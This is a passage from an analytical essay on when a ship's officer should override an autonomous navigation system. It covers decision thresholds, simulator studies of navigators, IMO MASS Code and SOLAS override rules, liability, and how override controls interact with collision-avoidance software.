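Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the harm that an override would avert if it is, and F the harm that an override does if it isn't. If she overrides, the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If she leaves the system alone, it is pB. She should override when

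pB > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + B)

When B is 100 times F, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. When B is 10 times F, it is 1/11, or about 9%. She would need to think the danger more than 50% likely only if the two harms were equal.

By the same reasoning, the nervous officer does less harm than her colleague. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless override (B = 100F), her 2 missed dangers and 99 needless overrides add up to 299F, and her colleague's 20 missed dangers add up to 2,000F. The colleague would do better only if a missed danger were less than 5.5 times as bad as a needless override.

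Both p and B are easy to misread. B is the harm that the override averts, which is less than the harm of the collision if she acts so late that the override might fail. p is the chance of a danger that the ANS will not deal with, so a vessel on a collision course adds little to p if the system is certain to turn to avoid it.

An officer who knew how often the system misses small boats would see a 33% chance that the speck on the water, which the display did not show, was a boat. If one such boat in five would be on a collision course, p is 6.7%, which is far above a threshold of 1% but below one of 9%. An officer who relied on the system's overall detection rate of 95% would get a p of just under 1% and, even with the 1% threshold, do nothing.

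This arithmetic shows why a cautious officer can be right to override on a suspicion that will usually prove false, and what would have to change to make her wrong. Nobody will do the calculation on a bridge, and nobody has good values for B and F.

### Why a needless override does more harm in traffic

A needless turn on an empty sea wastes a few minutes and some fuel, but in a crowded strait it can create a collision risk with a vessel that was going to pass clear, because the officers of other ships have planned around this ship's course. The ANS may also have chosen its course to clear several ships at once, and someone who takes over with only one of them in mind can easily put the ship at risk of hitting another.

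Suppose a needless turn in open water does a hundredth of the harm of a collision. In a strait with 20 ships nearby, suppose each ship adds a 0.5% chance that the turn causes a collision. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, so F rises from 0.01 to about 0.105 times the harm of a collision. If B stays the same, the threshold rises from 1% to 9.5%. B would actually fall a little, because a justified turn runs the same risk with the other 20 ships.

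These inputs are invented, but an experiment has produced needless overrides that did exactly this kind of harm.

### Seven navigators and 56 decisions

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, describe tests in a full bridge simulator in Norway. The seven participants were final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships, and could not follow each one in detail. When a ship met a difficult situation, the system called the participant to that ship's bridge.

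There, a chart display showed the ship's original route and the manoeuvre the system proposed. The participant had one to two minutes before the ship began the manoeuvre on its own, and could let it go ahead or take over. The participants didn't know that the system was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had planned each manoeuvre in advance, and the autopilot followed it.

The eight traffic situations came from a set of 1,010 real ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway that is three to four nautical miles wide where the ships meet. The participants' own ship was a manoeuvrable 80-metre container feeder. Three experts independently assessed the proposed manoeuvres, and the method calls for dropping any scenario on which they disagree. In four of the eight scenarios, the proposal was sub-optimal and the participant should preferably have departed from it, but Madsen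 and colleagues note that none of the four would have caused a collision. A "missed danger" in this experiment therefore means that the participant let a poor manoeuvre go ahead.

Seven people each completed eight scenarios, giving 56 runs, half of which called for an override. They missed as many necessary overrides as they made needless ones, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all equal. That figure was at most 75%, compared with an average of 50% for tossing a coin. Participants made at least 7 needless overrides in the 28 runs where the system needed no help, with five in one scenario and at least two more by the most active participant in other scenarios.

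Results varied widely between scenarios. In Scenario 8, all seven participants correctly intervened. In Scenario 5, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need, so only 29% chose correctly. They may have done so partly because a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship when the rules entitled the ferry to hold its course, which a navigator would not expect. Participants generally did well in the simple scenarios, where they could infer the system's reasoning from its plan.

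The participants varied just as much. Participant 1 took over in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four that needed it and three of the four that didn't, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 25%. Participant 4 took over only twice and so missed at least half of the needed overrides. Participant 7 had the highest accuracy and did well on both sensitivity and specificity. The quickest override came after 15 seconds, which is very little time to understand the traffic in a fjord with several ferries.

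Two of the needless overrides in Scenario 5 led to a close-quarters situation, in which the ships came dangerously near each other. In interviews afterwards, neither navigator knew this had happened, and both believed they had understood the traffic and acted adequately. Their unawareness is more worrying than the error itself, because an officer who doesn't notice a near miss will remember the override as a success and have no reason to act differently next time.

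Not all of the needless overrides were mistakes in that sense. Several participants agreed with the proposed manoeuvre and took over only to carry it out sooner, which is often good seamanship. They could have done this without an override if the system had a button to start the manoeuvre at once.

### Feeling that one understands

The results don't support a rule that the officer should override when she doesn't understand what the system is doing. After the runs, participants rated how easily they had understood the way the system arrived at its suggestions, and the average was 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings had no visible connection with accuracy, and people who felt they understood less did not clearly intervene more.

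A feeling of understanding the system looks like a poor guide to when to leave it alone, assuming that participants kept the same numbers in the questionnaire as in the runs. Participants 1 and 4 rated their understanding at 74 and 72, although one took control seven times and the other twice. Participant 7, who made the best decisions, gave a middling 59 and was the least comfortable relying on the system for critical decisions, at 16. Seven people are too few to rule out a link between felt understanding and good decisions, or to conclude that discomfort improves judgement.

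### What the experiment left out

The main limit of the study is that the system always detected the difficult situation, called the navigator and displayed a plan. In the fishing-boat case, the officer gets none of that. The experiment did not include any vessel that the system had missed. The researchers left that for future work and suggested running each scenario twice, with and without marks on the chart for the vessels that the system was taking into account.

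There are smaller reasons not to apply the percentages to a ship at sea. Half of the scenarios needed an override, whereas a real crew might go for months without needing one, and people are more likely to look for errors when they expect them. Dropping the scenarios on which experts disagree makes scoring possible but removes the cases that real officers would find hardest. The participants were also new to this way of working.

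### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later work by members of the same group has mostly been about what the system should display. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers did not improve every level of situational awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency to make decisions passively. Passive supervisors would presumably make fewer needless overrides but miss more dangers.

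Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, asked four experienced officers to accept or decline a system's proposals in four simulated encounters. The display compared each proposal with the original route and one alternative, and named the objective that the proposal improved most, such as passing distance. All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with one other vessel. One officer declined the proposal in a crossing with two vessels. When two vessels approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs.

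No expert panel judged those choices, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity. They suggest that experienced officers will sometimes disagree with a system even when it gives an explanation and has perfect data on the other vessels' positions, as it did in the simulation.

The explanations would also not help with a trawler the system has missed, because they appear only when the planner departs from the planned course or speed.

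*Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of the situational picture the system receives. This can help set standards for sensors, but it doesn't measure what a supervisor does when the picture is wrong. No one seems to have run the experiment with missing targets yet.

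### Override on any doubt, or check first?

The argument for overriding on any doubt is that a collision can kill people, while a needless turn usually wastes a few minutes, so even a small suspicion justifies acting. The ship also gets closer to the danger while the officer checks. A boat the system has missed won't appear on the display, so looking there for reassurance will falsely reassure the officer. Another argument is that officers whose master demands a written explanation after every needless override will soon get into the habit of overriding less, even when it is necessary.

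Rule 7 requires an officer who is unsure whether there is a risk of collision to assume there is. Here she is unsure whether the ANS is already dealing with the risk, which the rule doesn't cover. So Rule 7 doesn't settle whether she should override, though it seems to support doing so.

One reason to check first is that the system may have information she lacks. Someone who reached the bridge a minute ago may have a worse picture of the situation than the software, and the two navigators in Scenario 5 show that a person can fail to realise this even afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a mismatch between the person's picture and the system's raises stress and impairs decisions, so a disagreement is a bad time to trust a first impulse.

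How long she can afford to check follows from the same quantities as before. Let q be the chance that the delay makes the override fail, and suppose that the check settles the matter. Checking then has an expected harm of pqB, against (1 − p)F for overriding at once, so she should check if

q < (1 − p)F / (pB)

For the speck, with p at 6.7% and B at 100 times F, checking is worthwhile if the delay has less than a 14% chance of ruining the override. If she is 90% sure of the danger, the limit falls to about 0.1%, and she should act without checking further.

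A specific enough check resolves much of the disagreement. The crew member needs to check whether the system lists the vessel in the place where she sees it. If it doesn't, she has information the system lacks, and the lack of a warning on its display is no evidence that she is wrong. If the vessel is listed there and the system's plan merely looks odd, either she or the system could be missing something.

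### The fishing boat in three settings

On the open sea, with the trawler 3 miles ahead and nothing else in sight, the two approaches lead to the same action. The officer has about four and a half minutes to spare, so she can confirm that the bearing is steady and the trawler is not on the list before she takes control and turns. Checking is a mistake here only if she continues after the answer is clear. If the turn proves unnecessary, the ship arrives slightly late.

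If the same trawler is in a strait among 20 other vessels and she first sees it at 2 miles, she has little more than a minute to spare. The steady bearing and the trawler's absence from the list still make the danger very likely, far above the 9.5% needed to justify an override here, so she should override. Because of the traffic, she has to look to starboard before she turns that way. If she has only a suspicion, she should keep checking, because a p of 6.7% justified an override on the open sea but doesn't justify one here.

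Finding the trawler on the list is also less reassuring in a strait. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a stress test of a simplified collision-avoidance system that handles threatening ships one at a time, in order of priority. The test searches for movements of the other ships that make the system's own ship collide with at least one of them. A system with that weakness could list the trawler correctly and still steer toward it while avoiding something else, so the officer also has to check whether the planned track clears the trawler.

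Now suppose the system has the trawler on its list and is already turning to starboard to avoid it. The trawler has stopped 2 miles dead ahead to haul its nets. A second fishing boat has stopped to do the same 3 miles away, 20 degrees to the right of the ship's original heading, but the officer hasn't noticed it. She correctly estimates that a 20-degree turn would clear the trawler by 0.6 miles. The system turns the ship 40 degrees, and she can't see why.

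If she takes control and steadies the ship at 20 degrees, it will pass less than 0.1 miles from the second boat. The system's turn clears that boat by about 0.8 miles and the trawler by more than a mile. Overriding the system at any doubt would turn a safe manoeuvre into a near collision. Checking first adds very little risk, because the ship is already moving away from the only danger she knows about.

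Some puzzling plans are also poor, though. Madsen and colleagues describe a case with two ships approaching from starboard, in which the participants thought the proposed route turned to port across both bows. It would have passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to widen the gap to the other. The participants couldn't see that this was the aim, but the plan was still one of the four sub-optimal ones. All seven asked for a function that would fast-forward the situation and show the outcome, which would have cleared up the confusion without an explanation of the reasoning.

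### Slowing down or taking full control

An unsure officer can also reduce speed, which is technically an override of one function, and leave the steering to the ANS while she checks. The short manoeuvres that Christensen and colleagues tested in the harbour similarly give a person time to take over without changing the voyage plan. If the ANS has missed a trawler, the officer has to begin the slowdown herself.

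Slowing down does less harm than a needless turn, but it also prevents less harm when the danger is real. Suppose it does a tenth as much harm as F when there is no danger, and prevents 60% of the harm when there is, by giving her time to find out and act. If B is 100 times F, she should slow down once p exceeds about 0.2% and take full control once it exceeds about 2%.

Slowing down has clear limits. A ship that slows down without changing course is still heading for the trawler. Dropping from 18 knots to 12 at a distance of 3 miles extends the time available from ten minutes to somewhat less than fifteen, because a large ship loses speed gradually. In a strait, there may be another ship close behind. A stand-on vessel must at first keep its speed, and a ship responds less well to its rudder when moving slowly. One officer in the study by Jose and colleagues remarked that crews rarely slow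 down to avoid a collision unless they have to. That is probably true of their habits, but an officer who needs time to think has a better reason to slow down than one who has already decided where to steer.

### An order of questions

The officer can put the checks in an order that gets the quickest and most decisive ones done first:

1. Is there time to check? If the vessel is already close to the latest range for action, she takes full control and turns towards water that she can see is clear.
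2. Is the vessel on the system's list, in the place where she sees it? If not, she takes full control as soon as she has looked where she means to turn.
3. If it is listed, does the system's present or planned track clear it? If the ship is turning and the bearing has begun to change steadily, she leaves the system alone and keeps watching.
4. If the manoeuvre still makes no sense, what else might the system be avoiding? She looks at the radar and AIS in the direction that it is steering away from.
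5. Would her own manoeuvre clear every other vessel? If she can't tell, she slows down while she finds out, provided that no ship is close behind and the rules don't require her to hold her speed. If the doubt remains when the time runs out, she takes full control.
6. After an override, is any vessel now closer than it would have been? She checks all of them again, starting with the ones she wasn't thinking about when she took over.

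## Who may override, and what the rules require

If the master isn't ready in time, the officer who has seen the trawler has to take control without him. International rules allow this and, in an emergency, call for it. They are less clear about what happens when someone ashore can also steer the ship and who is responsible for a collision with a boat that the ANS never detected.

### The officer of the watch

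Under the watchkeeping rules of the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, the officer of the watch is the master's representative and has primary responsibility for safe navigation. She must call the master at once if the traffic worries her or if she is in any doubt. She must also act immediately when the ship's safety requires it, so she need not wait for him to arrive before overriding the ANS.

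When the master reaches the bridge, the officer of the watch remains responsible until he tells her specifically that he has taken over and both of them understand this. The rule matters more on a ship with an autonomous navigation system, because each of them could assume that the other had switched it off.

A lookout or an engineer may be the first to see a boat that the system has missed. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) allows a change from automatic to manual steering only by a responsible officer or under that officer's supervision, so the lookout or engineer has to report the boat and let the officer act. This depends on an officer being close by. If a seaman on deck sees a trawler while the bridge is empty, he needs to know whom to call and whether he may slow the ship in the meantime. The company should decide both before it lets anyone leave the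 bridge.

A company might respond to a series of needless overrides by ordering its officers never to disengage the autonomous navigation system without the master's permission. An officer who obeyed that order while a trawler came closer would break the watchkeeping rules.

### The master's discretion and manual steering

Two regulations in SOLAS chapter V, which deals with navigation, bear directly on an override. Under regulation 34-1, the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship and any other person must not prevent or restrict the master from taking or carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. "Any other person" is broad enough to include an operator ashore or the maker of the ANS.

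The test is the master's professional judgement at the time, so the regulation also protects an override that later proves unnecessary. It does not protect the master from legal action if a turn made during the override causes a collision with another ship.

Regulation 34-1 mentions only the master. An officer who overrides the system on her own relies on the watchkeeping rules and on the master's standing orders, the written instructions he leaves for each watch. He can extend some of his protection to her with an order such as "If you doubt that the system has detected a vessel, take control and call me."

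Regulation 24 covers heading and track control systems. In dense traffic, restricted visibility and all other hazardous situations, the crew must be able to take manual control of the steering immediately. The officer must have a qualified helmsman available without delay and ready at all times to take over. The crew must also test the manual steering after long use of the automatic system and before entering waters that call for special caution.

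The regulation was written with autopilots in mind. An ANS that steers through the ship's track control system seems to fall under it, but the maker of one that moves the rudder directly could argue that the regulation doesn't apply. An empty bridge raises a more practical problem. On a clear day in open water, nobody would think the situation hazardous enough to call a helmsman, but the trawler the system missed still makes it hazardous. A master who has to come from his cabin can't take control "immediately" in any ordinary sense.

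A flag state, the country where the ship is registered, may accept a different arrangement. Under the MASS Code, IMO asks for a record attached to the ship's safety certificate that lists every authorised deviation from the ordinary rules. The crew can check this record to see whether the flag state has relaxed the steering rule for their ship.

### When the crew and a remote operator disagree

According to IMO, the master should be on board if anyone else is, and may work from a remote operations centre (ROC) only when the ship carries nobody. Several people may take turns as master during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. The company's safety procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority. The master of a crewed ship therefore has the final decision, though a remote operator who disagrees can warn and advise.

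The authority of the officer of the watch and the remote operator is less certain. The Code allows them to share a watch if the company sets clear lines of authority, but it does not specify which of them prevails. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that the committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so each company has to decide the question itself.

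The Code's definition of an override includes taking control from a remote operator as well as from software. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the ROC should clearly show which place that is. An ANS should allow override from any location where control of navigation "can be exercised." This could mean any place with suitable controls, or only the place that has control at that moment. It should mean the first, because otherwise the officer on the bridge might have no working override while the ROC is in control.

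Suppose the ROC is steering when the officer sees the trawler 2 miles ahead, and the operator replies that the radar picture is clear. If she acted alone, she would have 1 minute 10 seconds to spare. If they argue for a minute and then make one unnecessary transfer of control, which takes half a minute, they will overrun that margin by 20 seconds.

A sensible rule would give control to whichever of the officer and the operator can see a vessel that the other can't, unless the other can name a specific danger in the proposed manoeuvre. The operator could refuse because there is a second boat 20 degrees to starboard, but not just because the display is clear. If a thermal camera shows a boat at night that the officer can't find, she should treat the operator's warning as grounds for doubt under the collision regulations and act on it. But if she is already turning to avoid another boat, the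 operator should not take the steering from her, because an interrupted turn may leave the ship heading for either boat.

### What the MASS Code asks for

Five parts of the IMO's Code are relevant to whether a person can override an autonomous navigation system, but some help more than others when the system has missed a vessel.

| Provision | What the ship should provide | What people should do or be able to do | Does it cover a missed vessel? |
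|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and control (8.7) | Ample time and enough information to take over | Understand the system's output, check its decisions and override it | Yes in its wording, since no alert is needed first |
| Controllability (10.7) | Accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and a quick way to take control | Check at any time that the output is accurate | Yes, if they have evidence from outside the system |
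| Alert management (13) | Alerts that attract attention and explain the consequences | Judge the urgency and respond | No, unless a person raises the alarm |
| Watchkeeping (14.3) | Duties designed to keep the watchkeeper attentive | Keep an effective watch, on board or ashore | Indirectly, by making it more likely that someone notices |
| Override (16.5) | A simple, independent control that works immediately | No separate duty | Only after someone has noticed |

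The strongest wording is in 8.7, which says that crew and remote operators who manage the ship's autonomous operations should "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task. Taken literally, this would rule out letting everyone qualified sleep while relying on the ANS to wake them. A flag state could read it more loosely and accept a crew that can respond within a time set out in the approved plan of operations. That reading works only for dangers the system alerts the crew to, since no design can guarantee them ample time to deal with a boat the system hasn't detected.

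The usefulness of provision 10.7 depends on how the authority approving the ship interprets "accurate". An operator who sees only finished tracks can't check whether one is missing, so a flag state could reasonably use this provision to require that a ROC also receive the radar image and camera view.

The alert provisions help least with the trawler, because all of their examples are conditions that the system itself has to recognise. The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, but this doesn't help him if there are no alerts. A provision on emergency alarms may help. When such an alarm is activated, designated people, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. The wording doesn't specify that software must raise the alarm, so one that an officer raises by hand would seem to count.

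Under 14.3, a company should design the work of a watch to maintain attention, which fits the evidence on how lookouts lose it. The Code limits neither monitoring time nor the number of ships per operator. It does suggest that a flag state may need to review its approval when a ROC whose operators were approved for one ship adds a second. The weakness of these provisions is that an inspector can't easily test whether an operator will still be attentive at four in the morning, whereas testing an override button takes a minute.

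An independent override control should not rely on the system it is meant to overrule, so a button that only signals the ANS software to release the steering would not be enough. The override provision is in a part of the Code whose chapters a flag state may waive, depending on how the ship operates, whereas the general principle in 8.7 is in a part that applies in all cases. The Code therefore protects a person's ability to intervene more firmly than any particular means of intervening.

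### Which ships the Code covers, and from when

All of these provisions use the word "should". The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no government has to apply it. A flag state can make it binding on its own ships through national law or through the conditions of a certificate.

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS when the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient for them. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tons. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

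Chapter I generally covers only international voyages. All four Japanese ships in commercial service sail on domestic routes, and one is a passenger ferry, so the Code would not by itself apply to any of them, though Japan can still use it as a model. The SOLAS chapter on navigation generally covers domestic voyages as well, so its rule on immediate manual steering matters more to those crews at present.

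MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version. Development is due in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's report of the session. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. Even if these dates hold, crews will work under voluntary rules for five and a half years.

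In the meantime, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", a trial period in which governments and companies report how the Code works in practice. The committee agreed to this in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) gives the dates of the next meeting, where governments are due to discuss the framework. The U.S. Coast Guard expects them to finalise it there.

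The committee also deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to the trial phase, so the part of the Code most relevant to the officer may still change. The reporting form will largely determine what regulators can learn. The working group has yet to design it, though Japan has proposed a standard one. If the form covers only accidents and takeover requests, it will omit cases like the trawler that passed half a mile clear and the officer who prevented a collision unprompted. A useful form would record every override, whether a takeover request came first, and whether the override proved necessary. Regulators could then estimate how many overrides were needless, but they would still need replays of the raw radar and video to find the missed dangers.

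### A stricter national rule

National rules can require certain crew on the bridge as well as a working override. For tankers in American waters, section 164.13 of title 33 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires two licensed deck officers on the bridge, one of whom may be a pilot. A tanker may use its autopilot only if a qualified helmsman is at the helm and ready at all times to take manual control.

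The MASS Code calls for an override that works immediately, whereas the American rule requires a person beside it. If the cargo ship in the running case had a helmsman at the wheel, the half minute allowed for transferring control might shrink to a few seconds, which would reduce the latest range for action by up to 0.15 miles. The second officer might help more, because another person looking out makes it more likely that someone sees the trawler at all.

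However, the rule is expensive and removes much of the reason for buying an ANS. Applying it to every autonomous ship would make smaller watches impossible. It makes the most sense for dangerous cargo in busy water, and less sense on an ocean passage. In its August post on the MASS Code, the U.S. Coast Guard announces no comparable rule for autonomous ships in general. It describes the Code as a supplement to existing law and a source of experience for later rules.

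### Who takes the blame

Under the MASS Code, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions among the main issues that an earlier IMO review left unresolved. Making the master responsible settles part of the question of the master's legal role, but not whether the master deserves blame when the autonomous navigation system misses a boat.

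Supporters of giving a human final authority argue that it keeps responsibility clear. If the ship sinks a trawler, the fishermen's families need someone to answer for it. Without a responsible master, the shipowner could blame the software company, which could blame the radar maker, and perhaps no one would be at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Supporters can also argue that an officer who expects to answer for a collision has a strong reason to keep a careful lookout.

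Critics reply that final authority means little if the person who holds it lacks the information or time to use it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, protecting the company that built or ran it.

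People discussing this problem often cite a road accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the company faced no criminal charge.

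The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she is a poor example of someone punished for what she could not affect. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted the company for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. The company had given her a monotonous job that people do badly, and only she was prosecuted. The Board had also criticized both the crew and the company after the Royal Majesty ran aground.

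Both sides have a point about the trawler, but they have different versions of the accident in mind.

| What happened | Could the person have known? | Could the person have acted? | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer saw the trawler at 2 miles and waited too long for the ANS to turn | Yes | Yes | The officer, and the company if its orders discouraged overrides |
| The officer was doing paperwork that the company expected during the watch | Yes, by looking up | Yes | Both |
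| The crew was resting with the bridge empty, as approved, and received no call | No | No | The company and those who approved the arrangement |
| One operator ashore was watching three ships and missed the trawler on one | Only by luck | Only after noticing | The company that set the workload |

A rule that holds the master responsible in all four cases is clear, but in the last two it gives the master, rather than the company, a reason to improve. The master can't make the ANS detect more boats, but the company can buy better sensors, keep someone on the bridge or give each operator fewer ships.

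### Compensation and punishment

Part of the dispute comes from treating compensation and punishment as the same question. After a collision, the shipowner or its insurer normally pays for damage caused by the crew's negligence. The officer and the master risk their licences and, in some countries, prosecution. The fishermen's families can receive compensation without a court first finding an officer guilty.

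Under ordinary collision law, victims' families usually have to show that someone on the other ship's side was at fault. This could be difficult if the crew followed an approved procedure and the autonomous navigation system had passed its tests. According to IMO's report of the May session, one government raised the idea of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, under which the owner would pay whether or not anyone had been careless. The preamble that IMO adopted does not mention liability.

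Strict liability would help the families and make the owner pay for the system's mistakes, though the owner could still try to recover the money from the software company. It would also remove one reason to blame the officer, since the families' payment would no longer depend on blaming her. Whether she should keep her licence would still depend on what she could have known and done.

The ship's records will strongly affect that decision. IMO asks for logs complete enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and says that software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. But the ANS log will show an empty sea, an unchanged course and no override, so an investigator could easily conclude either that nothing was visible or that the officer had plenty of time and did nothing. The voyage data recorder, which stores the radar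 image and the sound on the bridge, may show whether there was an echo and whether anyone mentioned it, but neither record shows what the officer could see through the window.

Under the Code, logged data should be kept for at least 30 days. That is long enough after a collision, which everyone notices. But if the navigation system misses a trawler that passes safely, the evidence may be lost unless someone checks the data within that time.

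### How blame affects the decision to override

The officer will also think about the consequences for herself, which can change how likely danger must be before she acts. Suppose that a needless override brings her one unit of trouble, in written explanations and an annoyed master, and that taking the blame for a collision would bring 20. If the display was empty, she may expect investigators to blame her only half the time, so the expected trouble from a collision is 10 units. By the same reasoning as for the ship's safety, she protects herself best by overriding only when the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

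There is a 6.7% chance that the speck on the water is dangerous. That is far above the 1% threshold based on the harm of a collision in open water, but below the crew member's personal threshold, so she has a selfish reason to do nothing. If she were certain to take the blame, her threshold would fall to 1/21, or just under 5%, and she would override. To this extent, people who want clear responsibility are right that it can improve behaviour.

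The company can achieve more by reducing the trouble an officer faces after a needless override. If that trouble falls to a tenth of what it was, her threshold for overriding drops to about 1%, even when she expects to be blamed only half the time. But if she faced no trouble at all, she would have no personal reason to hold back in a crowded strait, where a needless turn can cause a collision. The company should therefore review each override without punishing honest mistakes. The threat of blame, or protection from it, will not help an officer who has not seen the boat.

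## Taking manual control and manoeuvring clear

When the officer decides to override the ANS, the trawler is 2 miles ahead and she has little more than a minute to spare. She still has to find out which controls respond to her, stop the software from steering the ship back, and turn without putting the ship into another vessel's path.

### Rudder, engine and route

An ANS may control the rudder, engine power and route, and an override may give the officer only some of them. If she takes control of only the rudder, the software may keep setting the engine power and keep the old route in memory. If she takes control of only the engine and slows down, the software keeps steering towards the trawler. A system that adjusts speed to arrive on time could even restore the power a minute later, so a manual power reduction should last until a person cancels it.

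She also has to choose how to steer. Hand steering takes full attention, so an officer alone on the bridge can't also search the water to starboard properly. If she instead sets the autopilot to a heading 30 degrees to the right, she can look out while the ship turns. But many autopilots limit the rudder angle to keep turns gentle, so she needs the wheel for an emergency turn.

Before relying on either method, she has to check that she has control. In the MASS Code, IMO asks for software that gives operators accurate feedback and, where necessary, confirmation. A display naming the station in control is useful, but rudder movement is better evidence. Steering gear that meets the SOLAS standard moves the rudder by more than 2 degrees a second, so a 10-degree order shows on the rudder indicator within about 5 seconds. The heading may take most of a minute to change by 10 degrees. If the rudder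 hasn't moved after 5 seconds, she should use the emergency override immediately rather than wait for the bow to swing.

### Three kinds of override control

| Control | What the officer does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated switch | Presses a button, then steers | Hard to do by accident | She has to know where the button sends control |
| Takeover on touch | Moves the wheel or lever, or picks a course on a screen | Her first order is also the override | An elbow can trigger it, and it may end when she lets go |
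| Partial override | Changes only the speed or only the heading | Disturbs the voyage least | She and the software control the same ship, and she may forget who has what |

Another drawback of switching to manual is that the operator has to analyse the encounter again from the beginning, find a safe course and steer it, with hardly any help from the software, according to *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

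They designed a system that accepts a human decision without shutting the software out. It draws a chart with changes of heading along one axis and changes of speed along the other, so that every point is a possible manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre **u**, the software predicts the ship's position **p**(t, **u**) and the other vessel's position **q**(t). It colours the point red if

|**p**(t, **u**) − **q**(t)| < d

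at any future time t, where d is a safety distance. In the tests d was 0.2 miles, for a ship 88 metres long. An asterisk marks the manoeuvre that the software prefers. The operator can leave it alone, in which case the ship carries it out, or choose another point. Control passes to the operator as soon as the software detects an input, and an alarm sounds if the chosen point is red.

Huang and colleagues compared 14 kinds of collision-avoidance algorithm and chose this one because only it could offer a single best manoeuvre, several alternatives and a complete map of dangerous manoeuvres. They designed the software to leave the COLREGs to the operator. In one simulated encounter, the ship was heading north at 10 knots and had to give way to another heading south-west at the same speed. The software proposed a turn to port, which the rules did not allow there. When the simulated operator chose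 starboard instead, the ship kept to that choice.

### Why the ship might turn back towards the trawler

The order of the software's rules explains why it didn't swing back. At every step, the software takes the velocity that follows the planned route if that velocity is safe. If not, it keeps the last ordered velocity, provided that one is safe. It looks for the nearest safe alternative only if both are unsafe. In the simulation, the other ship made the planned route unsafe, so the software kept the starboard turn that the operator had ordered.

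If the system has missed a trawler, the chart shows no red area for it. When the officer orders a turn to starboard, the software calculates at the next step that the planned route is safe and, as the rules are written, returns to it. The alarm for dangerous choices would stay silent even if she chose a course straight at the trawler.

The software would also undo the turn while doing so was still dangerous. One minute into the moderate turn described earlier, the ship has turned 17 degrees but moved only about 41 metres to the right of its old track. If the software resumes then, it puts the ship back on a collision course with the trawler, which is less than a mile away.

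The simulations included a milder version of this problem. When a ship's planned course was just outside the red area, the ship would return to that course, then turn away again when a new calculation showed it was unsafe. To a skipper watching from a trawler, the ship would seem not to have settled on a course. Huang and colleagues attributed this mainly to approximations in the predicted motion and reduced it by changing which speed and direction the controller tracks.

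These problems don't rule out the design, which works as intended when the system has detected everything. The study was also a computer simulation, and Huang and colleagues leave the timing of control transfers and the mixing of human and machine orders to later research. But when the system has missed a vessel, an override that starts when someone touches the wheel has to stay in force after they let go, until a person deliberately ends it.

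The officer could also mark the trawler on the display by hand, so that the planner treats it as an obstacle. The chart would then be useful again, because it would show her which courses clear both the trawler and the ships the system already tracks. She should begin to turn before marking the trawler, and she would have to update the mark as it moves.

### How the USS John S. McCain lost its steering without a fault

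The best-documented failures to transfer control come from ships without an ANS. The crew of the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain had 14 people on watch on the bridge, but they transferred control of the steering without noticing and then could not find it before the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC.

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) has 27 findings, which PassageMaker reproduces in full.

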